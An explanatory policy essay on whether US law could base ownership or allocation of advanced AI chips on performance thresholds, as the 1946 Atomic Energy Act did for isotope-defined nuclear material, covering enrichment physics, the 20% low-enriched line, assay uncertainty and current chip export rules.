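# Nuclear material defined by isotope and AI chips defined by performance: can ownership or allocation rest on either?

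## The two things being defined, and what a legal definition has to do

United States law places special controls on some nuclear materials and some computer chips. Congress defined the nuclear materials by isotope, a property of the atoms. The Commerce Department defines advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models, by how fast they calculate and by a few related figures. In 1946 Congress used its definition to make the government the owner of all such nuclear material in the country. The controls on chips are more limited. Exporters need a license to send covered chips to certain places or customers, but the chips remain private property. Whether a state could use a performance definition to own or ration AI chips depends on what kinds of control each type of definition can support.

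### Isotopes, fission and enrichment

The nucleus of an atom contains protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element (92 for uranium, 94 for plutonium), while the number of neutrons can vary, and each variant is called an isotope. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146; the number in the name is the total of protons and neutrons. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically.

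Uranium-235 can sustain a fission chain reaction, and uranium-238 cannot do so by itself. Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, usually after it absorbs a neutron, and it releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process continues as a chain reaction. A reactor holds that average at one, while in a bomb it is higher. At an average of two, the eightieth generation alone would split about as many nuclei as half a kilogram of uranium contains, and the whole process would take roughly a millionth of a second. *Special Nuclear Material*, an explanatory page from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, lists uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239 as the fissile isotopes that could, in concentrated form, be the main ingredient of a nuclear explosive.

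Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Enrichment is the process of raising that share, and the word also refers to the share itself. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by about one percent. The plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the share a little. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and uranium-233 from thorium, and a chemical plant can then extract either one from the used fuel.

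### What an AI chip does

A chip handles an AI model as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and runs it by multiplying other numbers by those weights and adding up the products. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the dominant maker, built its hardware around that one task. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, because each of the 16 results is a sum of four products. The specialized units Nvidia introduced in 2017 each did all 64 in one tick of the chip's clock, and a single chip carries hundreds of them working in parallel.

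Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the circuits that handle them are smaller and faster, and AI models work well enough with them that Nvidia's 2024 generation of chips handles 4-bit numbers directly. A chip therefore has a separate speed for each bit length, and many chips have a higher speed still for data in which half the entries are zero. A legal definition based on speed has to specify which of these counts. The US rule multiplies each speed by its bit length and uses the highest result.

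Fast arithmetic also helps only if memory delivers numbers quickly enough. Consider a hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and whose memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so 2.5 trillion numbers arrive each second, and the arithmetic units stay busy only if each number is used in about 400 operations. Training can achieve this because it processes many examples together using the same weights. A chatbot replying to a single user typically can't, because for every word it reads all the weights it needs from memory and uses each one once. Memory speed then limits how fast it can reply, and faster arithmetic would add almost nothing.

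Links between chips matter for a related reason. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in one cluster. Those chips split the work and have to exchange partial results, so slow links leave them waiting. One policy idea in the paper is to physically limit chip-to-chip networking, to cap how much computing power anyone can combine.

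Sastry and colleagues also compare AI chips to uranium, though they concede that the parallel is inexact. In their comparison, ore becomes yellowcake (a uranium concentrate) and then enriched uranium, while raw materials become chips, which then produce a trained model. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor. The mismatch matters for a legal definition because uranium is the material being processed, whereas chips do the processing. A single chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data center to an enrichment plant. Enriched uranium also has a fairly narrow range of uses and can't be copied, whereas a trained model has many uses, and once its weights are public, a person with moderate expertise can run it without the computing power that training took. On this account, a law about chips is closer to a law about centrifuges than to one about uranium.

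### What Congress did in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and called for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". The Act defined fissionable material as plutonium, uranium enriched in isotope 235, and anything else the Commission chose to add. Congress gave the Commission legal ownership of everything that met this definition, including material produced later. Meeting the definition was enough, so no official had to seize or buy the material first. Private laboratories could still hold and work with it, but only with the Commission's permission. Congress replaced the term with "special nuclear material" in 1954 and gave up compulsory ownership in 1964. Private companies may now own the material, and the NRC licenses them to possess it.

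### What the export rules do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the US controls on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each entry on its list of controlled goods has a short code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, which contains the performance thresholds.

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the destination and the customer as well as the code. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places needs a license to receive the chips anywhere in the world. In November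 2026 BIS added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, but exempted companies with US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective that July, loosened controls by giving the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies license-free access to advanced computing items.

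The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the policy officials use to review it. Under a "presumption of denial", they start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to meet conditions, such as showing that US customers will face no delay and having an independent US laboratory test samples from each shipment. The presumption of denial stayed in place for more powerful chips.

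The November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "AI". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order that President Trump issued in September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still do not follow the order. In the rule, the new term only replaces "AI", although elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. The change does not affect which chips are controlled, because the thresholds in the ECCN entry determine that. BIS published the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with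 writing it.

### Ownership, allocation and licensing

The 1946 Act set up an ownership regime, in which everything that meets the definition belongs to the state. A licensing regime leaves ownership private but requires permission for a particular transfer or use, as when a company needs a license to ship a 3A090 chip to China. An allocation regime also leaves ownership private, but the state decides how much each user may have. The January 2026 rule includes a limited form of allocation as a license condition. A maker's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. This cap divides supply between countries, whereas a full allocation regime would also set each company's share.

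Ownership and allocation can overlap, because a state that owns a material still has to decide who gets it. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, for example, provided for a military committee to advise on allocating fissionable material for military research.

A mistake about what the definition covers does more harm under allocation than under export licensing, and more still under ownership. Suppose a company holds 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and the government's definition wrongly includes that model. Under export licensing, the mistake affects the company only when it wants to send chips abroad. It then has to apply for a licence and wait, and it may lose the sale, but correcting the classification solves the problem. Under allocation, the 10,000 chips count against the company's domestic quota, and it may have to cancel an order or switch machines off. Under ownership, $300 million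 of property passes to the government on the day the law takes effect, and a bank that lent against the chips loses its collateral. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so taxpayers would pay for chips the law was not meant to cover. Correcting the mistake would mean reversing all of these transactions.

The harm to people whom the definition covers by accident rises steadily from licensing to ownership. The harm from leaving out something dangerous follows this order less neatly. For example, a chip that goes abroad without the license it should have needed may never come back, even if the definition is later corrected.

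Licensing can also tolerate a less exact definition than ownership can, because whether an export is allowed depends on other facts too. The November rule requires a license for chips bound for some foreign data centers only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and it exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. A harmless chip that meets the performance thresholds may still be allowed out because of its destination, customer or purpose. Title can't depend on what an exporter knew. It has to be clear at every moment whether an ownership law covers any given object in the country, including one that sits in a warehouse and that nobody intends to sell, and that depends almost entirely on the definition.

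### Four tests for a definition

We can compare an isotope with a performance figure by asking four questions about each, which an old tax helps illustrate. From 1696, England taxed houses partly by their number of windows, as a rough proxy for the occupants' wealth.

A legal definition should use a property that two competent inspectors can measure and get the same answer, at a reasonable cost for the number of objects they have to check. An assessor could count windows from the street, for example, without needing the owner's help or relying on the owner's word.

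A legal definition should rest on a property that stays the same over time. A house with twelve windows in spring will have twelve in autumn unless someone alters the building. Even if the object doesn't change, the things around it may, and a threshold that once separated exceptional cases from ordinary ones can end up dividing the ordinary ones.

A legal definition should be hard to design around. The test is whether someone can cheaply change the property it relies on while keeping what made the object worth regulating. The window tax did badly on this test. Owners bricked up windows and builders put up houses with fewer of them, so owners paid less tax while remaining as rich as before. The test is hardest to pass when the people who make the object know exactly where the line is.

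One test of a legal definition is how closely it matches what the law is targeting. The window tax targeted wealth, but windows were a loose measure of it, since a crowded tenement could have more of them than a rich man's townhouse. For nuclear material and AI chips the target is harm, and a definition can err by catching harmless objects or by letting dangerous ones through. The tests can also conflict, because a definition that is easy to check may also be easy to evade. Windows made an attractive tax base because anyone could see and count them, but this also made it easy for homeowners to see which ones to brick up.

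## How the Atomic Energy Acts define nuclear material

### From the bill to the 1946 Act

The definition of fissionable material that Congress passed in 1946 differs in nearly every clause from the one in the original bill, and the changes affected ownership. Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill on December 20, 1945, according to a history from Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In his draft, fissionable materials "shall include" plutonium, uranium 235 and any other material the Commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through nuclear fission. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* reprints this wording as the 1946 definition, but the Act's wording is different.

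The draft's weak point was that it used the term "uranium 235" without qualification. A metric ton of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of that isotope, mixed atom by atom with the rest. The draft ordered anyone who owned fissionable material to transfer it to the Commission "forthwith". Read literally, this meant the owner of a ton of natural uranium had to hand over 7.1 kilograms that only an enrichment plant could extract. McMahon presumably didn't intend that, since the draft let people keep uranium ore as a "source material" and trade it under license. But refined uranium metal isn't ore, and the draft didn't clearly classify it.

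President Truman came closer to the final wording in a letter to McMahon of February 1, 1946 (Truman Library 1946). Truman wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable materials, and thought the drawbacks of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own them. He defined fissionable materials as uranium-235, plutonium, "or any substance enriched in these beyond its natural state". Ordinary uranium is outside that definition until someone enriches it.

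In section 5 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress settled on "uranium enriched in the isotope 235". The phrase covers the whole quantity of uranium, including the uranium-238. If a laboratory held a kilogram enriched to 4.5%, the government owned all 1,000 grams, not just the 45 grams of uranium-235. Congress needed no such qualifier for plutonium, which for practical purposes does not occur in nature, so any isotope counted. Congress also replaced "shall include" with "means", which limited the list to the named materials and any the Commission added.

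The Act also narrowed the Commission's power to add materials. McMahon's draft required only that a material could release substantial energy through fission, and uranium-238 can do that when fast neutrons from another source strike it. The Act required the energy to come from a "nuclear chain reaction of the material", which uranium-238 cannot sustain by itself.

A further clause, absent from the draft, covers "any material artificially enriched by any of the foregoing". Suppose a laboratory mixed 50 grams of plutonium into 950 grams of natural uranium. The plutonium already belonged to the government, and this clause extended the definition to the uranium, so nobody could escape it by diluting the material. The clause does not make clear whether it covers very weak mixtures. One kilogram of uranium at 4.5% uranium-235, mixed with nine kilograms of enrichment-plant waste at 0.25%, makes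 ten kilograms at about 0.68%. Adding the listed material artificially enriched the waste, but the mixture still has a slightly smaller share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

The definition ends by excluding source materials: uranium, thorium, and anything else that the Commission, with the President's approval, found "peculiarly essential" to making fissionable material. Ores counted as source materials only above a concentration that the Commission would set, and beryllium, which McMahon had listed, was left out. Natural uranium can release a great deal of energy in a chain reaction, and the wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, ran on it, so without the exclusion the Commission could have declared natural uranium fissionable and taken title to all of it. Private owners could keep natural uranium, but once it had been removed from the ground, anyone transferring more than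 a trivial amount needed a license.

Read literally, the exclusion of source materials would remove all uranium, even enriched uranium, from the definition of fissionable material, because uranium is a source material. That can't be what Congress meant. NRC regulations now avoid this problem by providing that source material does not include special nuclear material.

### How title passed to the Commission

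McMahon's draft required owners to hand over their title, which implies that they held it until then. Congress removed that step, and section 5 gave the Commission title "by virtue of this Act". A chemist who had forgotten a few grams of enriched uranium in a cupboard would still have lost title to them. The definition had no minimum quantity, so even a microgram of plutonium was government property.

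The same definition determined criminal liability. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer fissionable material without the Commission's authorization. A willful violation carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the offender intended to injure the United States, the penalty could be death, but only if the jury recommended it.

Congress promised just compensation to people who owned fissionable material when the Act passed, and to those who lawfully produced it later in privately financed research. It also promised compensation to anyone who owned another material when the Commission added it to the definition. It made no such promise to people who produced the material illegally.

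The Commission decided how much to pay. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it at once and could sue for the rest of what they thought the material was worth. If the Commission valued a sample at $100,000 and the owner thought it was worth $160,000, the owner would receive $50,000 and could sue for another $110,000. The sums were probably small in 1946, because the government's wartime program had made nearly all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country.

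### Special nuclear material

Congress rewrote the law in 1954 and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". The current text of the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) defines the term as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235, anything the Commission adds under section 51, and any material artificially enriched by these. The definition still excludes source material.

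Uranium-233 is the one isotope that the current list names and the 1946 list did not. Under the old wording, the Commission would have had to add it by a separate determination. Natural uranium contains essentially none, so almost any uranium-233 in a batch makes it "enriched" in that isotope. In the eCFR's *Definitions* (part of the online Code of Federal Regulations), the NRC's regulations also list "uranium 233" separately, which removes any doubt that the pure isotope is covered.

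The physical test for adding a material became broader. It no longer requires a chain reaction, only that the material be capable of releasing "substantial quantities of atomic energy". Congress defines atomic energy as energy from nuclear fission or "nuclear transformation". That definition seems broad enough to cover the fuels for nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei combine, and that may be why the new term does not mention fission.

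The procedure for adding a material, however, became much more demanding. Section 51 (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) requires the Commission to find that the material meets the energy test and that adding it is in the interest of the common defense and security. The President must then assent in writing. The Commission sends its findings and the President's assent to the energy committees of the House and Senate, and the addition can take effect only after 30 days with Congress in session.

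The count pauses whenever either house adjourns for more than three days. If the Commission filed ten days before a five-week recess, the recess would not count, and the addition could take effect 20 days after it ended, about 65 days after filing. The committees can waive some or all of the wait. The delay gives Congress time to pass a law against the addition, though Section 51 gives the committees no veto.

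These safeguards corrected an imbalance in the 1946 Act. The Commission had needed the President's approval to add a source material, which only made the material subject to licensing. But it could add a fissionable material on its own, even though doing so transferred all of that material in the country to the government.

The NRC, which took over the Commission's licensing work in 1975, has never added a material to the list, although a few unlisted ones, such as neptunium, can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. This could be because the original list was nearly complete or because the procedure is too burdensome to use for a marginal case, and the NRC's record alone isn't enough to determine which.

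### The end of compulsory ownership

The 1954 rewrite kept government ownership in section 52. Private companies could now own reactors, but the government owned the enriched fuel inside them. Congress repealed section 52 on August 26, 1964. According to the U.S. Code, the repeal "extinguished" only the title that the government held "solely by virtue of" that section's ownership clause. The government still owned enriched uranium that it had bought, for example.

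The change to private ownership took several years. The Commission could keep leasing fuel to reactor operators until the end of 1970. After that, it could generally supply them only by sale, and the remaining leases had to end by mid-1973.

Congress kept the definition of special nuclear material when it replaced government ownership with licensing. It could do so because a piece of uranium has the same isotopic content whoever owns it. Today no one may own the material without a license from the NRC, and the government can still requisition it if it pays just compensation.

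### Production facilities

Congress also had to define the plants that make nuclear material. In 1946 it defined them by capability, because it could not define them by isotope. A production facility was "any equipment or device capable of" producing fissionable material, along with important parts specially designed for it, "as determined by the Commission". To "produce" included separating fissionable material from other substances, so a production facility could be an enrichment plant or a chemical separation plant as well as a reactor.

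The Commission owned all such facilities except research equipment whose "potential production rate" was, in the Commission's opinion, too low to make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

The exception left a lot to judgment. A reactor running on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. Operating 300 days a year, a 1-megawatt reactor would make that much in 20 years and a 20-megawatt reactor in one. A 4-megawatt reactor would take five years, and Congress left the Commission to decide whether that was a reasonable period. Upgrades could also change the answer for the same reactor. Engineers designed the first large reactor at Hanford to run at 250 megawatts, but its operators ran it at more than 2,000 after upgrading it.

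In the current version, Congress has moved quantity into the definition of a production facility. The term now covers equipment that the Commission determines "by rule" to be capable of producing special nuclear material "in such quantity as to be of significance" to defense and security. Equipment also qualifies if it can produce the material in a way that affects public health and safety. Plutonium is special nuclear material whether or not any official knows about it, but equipment becomes a production facility only once the Commission has issued a rule that covers it.

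Congress had to adjust this definition three times between 1990 and 1996, while the list of isotopes needed no amendment. In 1990 it removed uranium enrichment equipment from the definition for domestic licensing but kept it in for exports, according to statutory notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, a customs-law website. Enrichment plants, which are among the most obvious producers of bomb material, still need a license, but under the rules for source and special nuclear material. A 1992 amendment brought plants that used one laser technique back into the definition, and a 1996 amendment, which misquoted the sentence it was changing, removed them again.

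Government ownership of production facilities is still the default under the U.S. Code's *Production facilities*, but licensed facilities are now an exception. The thresholds for AI chips, like the definition of a production facility, describe what a device can do, so they are closer in form to that definition than to a list of isotopes, whether or not chips and nuclear plants are otherwise comparable.

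### Measuring a sample

An isotopic assay measures the share of each isotope in a sample. For plutonium, chemical identification is enough to answer the legal question, since every isotope counts. For uranium, the analyst must determine whether the share of uranium-235 is above the natural level of 0.711% by weight.

Laboratories typically measure enrichment with a mass spectrometer. The analyst takes a few grams of the material, purifies the uranium and gives its atoms an electric charge. A magnetic field bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones. Detectors measure the two streams, and the ratio between them gives the enrichment.

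An inspector can also measure enrichment without opening the container. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 185.7 kiloelectronvolts, and ASTM, a standards organization, has a test method that uses them to measure uranium-235 shares from 0.2% to 97.5%. Uranium absorbs these rays strongly, so almost none reach the detector from deep inside a thick sample. The count rate therefore depends on the share of uranium-235 near the surface, not on how much uranium lies behind it. The inspector only has to correct for the container wall and assume that the contents are uniform.

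Suppose a steel can holds 15.00 kilograms of uranium oxide powder. A laboratory finds that uranium makes up 87.60% of the powder by weight, and that 4.50% of the uranium is uranium-235. The calculation takes two steps:

- Uranium: 15,000 g × 0.8760 = 13,140 g
- Uranium-235: 13,140 g × 0.0450 = 591.3 g

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world. Its *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives the measurement errors that a typical plant laboratory should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The agency bases most of these figures on more than 30 years of cases in which operators and inspectors measured the same material. Each figure is a standard uncertainty, so about two-thirds of results should err by no more than that amount.

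| Step | Result for the can | Usual error, as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | 15.00 kg | 0.03% |
| Sampling for uranium content | – | 0.2% |
| Analysis of uranium content | 87.60% | 0.07% |
| Sampling for isotopes | – | 0.05% |
| Isotope ratio by mass spectrometer | 4.50% | 0.14% |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.26%. The can contains 591.3 grams of uranium-235, give or take 1.5 grams. Sampling is the largest source of error, partly because powder absorbs moisture and is rarely uniform.

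A portable germanium detector is less precise. For low-enriched oxide in a thin steel container, the IAEA gives an error of 2.2% in the enrichment, or about 13 grams of uranium-235 for this can. That error may matter a great deal in accounting for missing material, but the can's contents clearly meet the definition, because their measured enrichment is 4.5%, plus or minus 0.1 percentage points, and that of natural uranium is 0.711%. A repeat measurement in 50 years would give the same result, since uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

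Dirty scrap is harder to measure because its composition varies widely from place to place. The IAEA puts the sampling uncertainty at 10% for both uranium content and isotope ratio. The quantity of uranium-235 in a drum of scrap could therefore be quite uncertain, but an average reading of 4.5% would still be far above the natural share.

Both enrichment and quantity affect how strictly the NRC regulates material that meets the definition. Some rules change at 20% enrichment. Another measure in the eCFR, the "effective kilogram", changes more gradually. For uranium at 1% enrichment or above, it is the uranium's weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The can comes to 13.14 × 0.045², or about 0.027 effective kilograms. At 90% enrichment, uranium containing the same 591.3 grams of uranium-235 would weigh only 657 grams but would count as 0.53 effective kilograms, 20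 times as much.

Assay is least able to settle the legal question when the share of uranium-235 is only just above the natural level. Enrichment plants store uranium as uranium hexafluoride in thick steel cylinders. For natural uranium in that form, the portable detector has an error of 6.1%, or about 0.04 percentage points, so it could not reliably tell uranium at 0.75% from natural uranium. A mass spectrometer could, because its error at that level is about 0.002 percentage points, but an inspector would have to send a sample to a laboratory.

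## Where the isotopic definition needs a chosen line

Reactor fuel at 4.5% uranium-235 and bomb material at 90% are both special nuclear material, because both are enriched above the natural level, but guarding them the same way would make little sense. Regulators therefore had to draw more lines within the definition, and physics only partly determined where.

### The 20% line and the three categories

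The NRC's definitions for nuclear material accounting, in eCFR's *§ 74.4 Definitions*, classify uranium as "high enriched" at 20% uranium-235 or more and "low enriched" below that. Congress uses the same figure in a nonproliferation statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §6324*. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Exemptions for certain quantities and kinds of special nuclear material*, the NRC exempts uranium below 20% from its strictest protection requirements, however much a company holds.

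The NRC also sorts special nuclear material into three categories by quantity. The limits below come from NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. For enriched uranium, the limits apply only to the weight of the uranium-235.

| Material | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235, in uranium at 20% or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
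| Uranium-235, in uranium from 10% to just under 20% | – | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium above natural but under 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |

The 15-kilogram can of 4.5% oxide powder from the assay example holds 591 grams of uranium-235, so it would take 17 such cans to reach even Category III. The rules change abruptly at 20%. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium at exactly 20% contain 5 kilograms of uranium-235 and fall in Category I, while ten metric tons at 19.75% stay in Category II despite containing 1,975 kilograms. By contrast, the NRC's effective kilogram rises with the square of enrichment, so a kilogram at 19.75% counts for 97.5% as much as a kilogram at 20%.

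For mixed holdings, the NRC adds the grams of uranium-235 (in uranium enriched to 20% or more) to 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233. A total of 5,000 is a "formula quantity" and puts the holding in Category I. A laboratory with 2,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium has a total of 4,500, and another 200 grams of plutonium would bring it to 5,000. The NRC multiplies plutonium by only 2 at the bottom of Category II, and by 1 at the bottom of Category III. The multiplier changes even though a gram of plutonium is equally potent in any quantity, because the multipliers are ratios between the NRC's own round-number thresholds for uranium-235 and plutonium: 5 kilograms to 2, 1,000 grams to 500, and 15 grams to 15.

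The IAEA uses its own round numbers, called significant quantities, to set goals for its inspectors. In the agency's 2022 definition, reprinted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, a significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...", allowing for losses in processing. The figures are 8 kilograms for plutonium or uranium-233, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235.

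The IAEA figure is four times the NRC's Category I limit for plutonium and five times the limit for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, probably because the two bodies were addressing different dangers. The NRC wants to stop a thief at one plant, who might combine several small hauls, while the IAEA wants to notice if a government diverts enough for a bomb.

### Where the 20% line came from

Below about 5 or 6% uranium-235, no practical amount of uranium can explode. Above that, the amount needed for a weapon falls as enrichment rises, with no physical threshold at 20%.

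Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces the figure to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of reactor development. President Eisenhower had offered the previous December to share nuclear material for peaceful purposes, and the government wanted American companies to sell research reactors abroad. A National Security Council directive required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade". Hafstad pointed out that nobody had officially defined weapons grade.

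He proposed limits on both enrichment and quantity. He treated uranium enriched up to 10% as safe in any quantity, on advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Between 10% and 20%, he considered it safe only if the importing country's total stock stayed under a cap, which shrank as enrichment rose and came to 31 kilograms of uranium at 20%. He went as high as 20% because American research reactors, which ran on weapon-grade fuel, would need only 20 to 25% more uranium-235 to do the same job with 20% fuel.

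The cap on quantity did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold several larger ones with 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium in the core, so a single reactor could exceed the cap once it had been refueled. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20% enrichment limit and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tons by 1978. That year the government started a program to move research reactors back to low-enriched fuel. An international study in 1980 called 20% a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. The enrichment limit had returned, but Brown and Glaser note that no one revived the limit on quantity.

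Domestic regulators arrived at the same number separately. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report in *Science* that the Atomic Energy Commission organized a new study in the mid-1960s and later exempted uranium enriched below 20%, in any quantity, from its domestic security rules. The NRC adopted the line for physical protection in 1979. The details remain classified, so the reasons for the exemption are partly guesswork. Kemp and colleagues suggest that it seemed harmless because only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The NRC's *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986) generally required newly licensed research reactors to use fuel below the line.

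A number that Hafstad had considered acceptable for small exports, with a cap, thus became a general boundary without one.

### How much of the work comes before the line

The 20% line also looks different once we measure effort. Engineers do this with separative work, which rests on a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the material becomes purer in either one. The separative work a plant performs is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

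Work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and depleted waste (called tails), and the lowercase letters are the uranium-235 share of each. The result is in separative work units, or SWU.

Take natural uranium at 0.711% as feed, tails of 0.3%, and one kilogram at 90% as the product. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, which fixes the quantities:

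- Feed: (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg
- Tails: 218.25 − 1 = 217.25 kg

The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Multiplying each by its quantity gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

If the plant stops partway and finishes later with the same tails, the two stages add up to the same 193 SWU, so the work done before the stop can be stated as a share of the total.

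| Stopping point | Uranium on hand | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 133 SWU | 69% |
| 10% | 9.2 kg | 160 SWU | 83% |
| 19.75% | 4.61 kg | 174.2 SWU | 90.3% |
| 20% | 4.55 kg | 174.5 SWU | 90.4% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Enriching uranium to the level of ordinary power-reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the effort of reaching 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths. With tails of 0.2%, the shares are 71% and 91%, so they don't depend much on the tails assumption. The early stages take so much work because they handle so much material. By 4.5%, the plant has discarded nine-tenths of the uranium it started with.

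So the legal line is a poor measure of how much enrichment work is left. At best it indicates whether someone could use the material in a weapon as it stands. That matters for a thief, who has no centrifuges, but a government that has them can enrich the material further. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) notes that converting a reactor to low-enriched fuel doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the fuel can go back into an enrichment plant. Lowering the line to 10% wouldn't change this much, since 83% of the work would still lie below it.

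### Fuel made to sit just under the line

Manufacturers commonly make research reactor fuel at 19.75%, presumably to leave room for error below the 20% line. Whether an inspector can confirm that the fuel is below the line depends on the instrument. If the portable detector from the previous section had the same 2.2% relative error at this level, a reading of 19.75% would be uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points, too much to tell which side of the line the fuel was on. A mass spectrometer with a relative error of 0.14% would be uncertain by only 0.03 points.

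Chip makers have also built products to sit just under a legal threshold, but a reactor operator who moves from 93% to 19.75% is mostly not evading the limit, because the change removes most of what made the old fuel dangerous. One argument against going lower is that less uranium-235 means more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. In *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, Glaser counted both the fresh uranium a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up in the used fuel, and concluded that a level just under 20% was a sensible choice for keeping the combined risk down.

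That analysis concerned research reactors. Developers of new power reactors now want uranium of the same enrichment in far larger amounts, and many of their cores would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The industry calls this fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Kemp and colleagues put its lower bound at 10% enrichment, and others put it at 5%. Most designers favor 19.75%, because extra uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design.

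Kemp and colleagues argue that one such reactor might contain enough uranium for a weapon without further enrichment. Using unclassified data, they put the practical lower limit for weapons at about 12% enrichment. They also cite J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos until 1973 and told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons. They want the weapons laboratories to review the question and independent experts to check the result. In the meantime, they suggest keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12%, or guarding large quantities above that level as Category I material.

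The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, was unpersuaded by the *Science* article, pointing out that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That is good evidence about small stocks under inspection, but the article is mainly about large ones. The society also objected that the article called material weapons-usable merely because a finite amount could sustain a chain reaction. This seems only partly fair, since the article also included estimates of explosive yields.

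The society had a stronger argument when it said that the form of the fuel matters. It considered a weapon impossible to make from certain advanced fuels, and an enrichment figure doesn't measure a fuel's form. It also wanted any new definition to go through the IAEA, because one that applied only in the United States would undercut decades of international agreement. I would give that objection less weight if the change were only to domestic guarding rules, where the NRC's kilogram limits already differ from the IAEA's.

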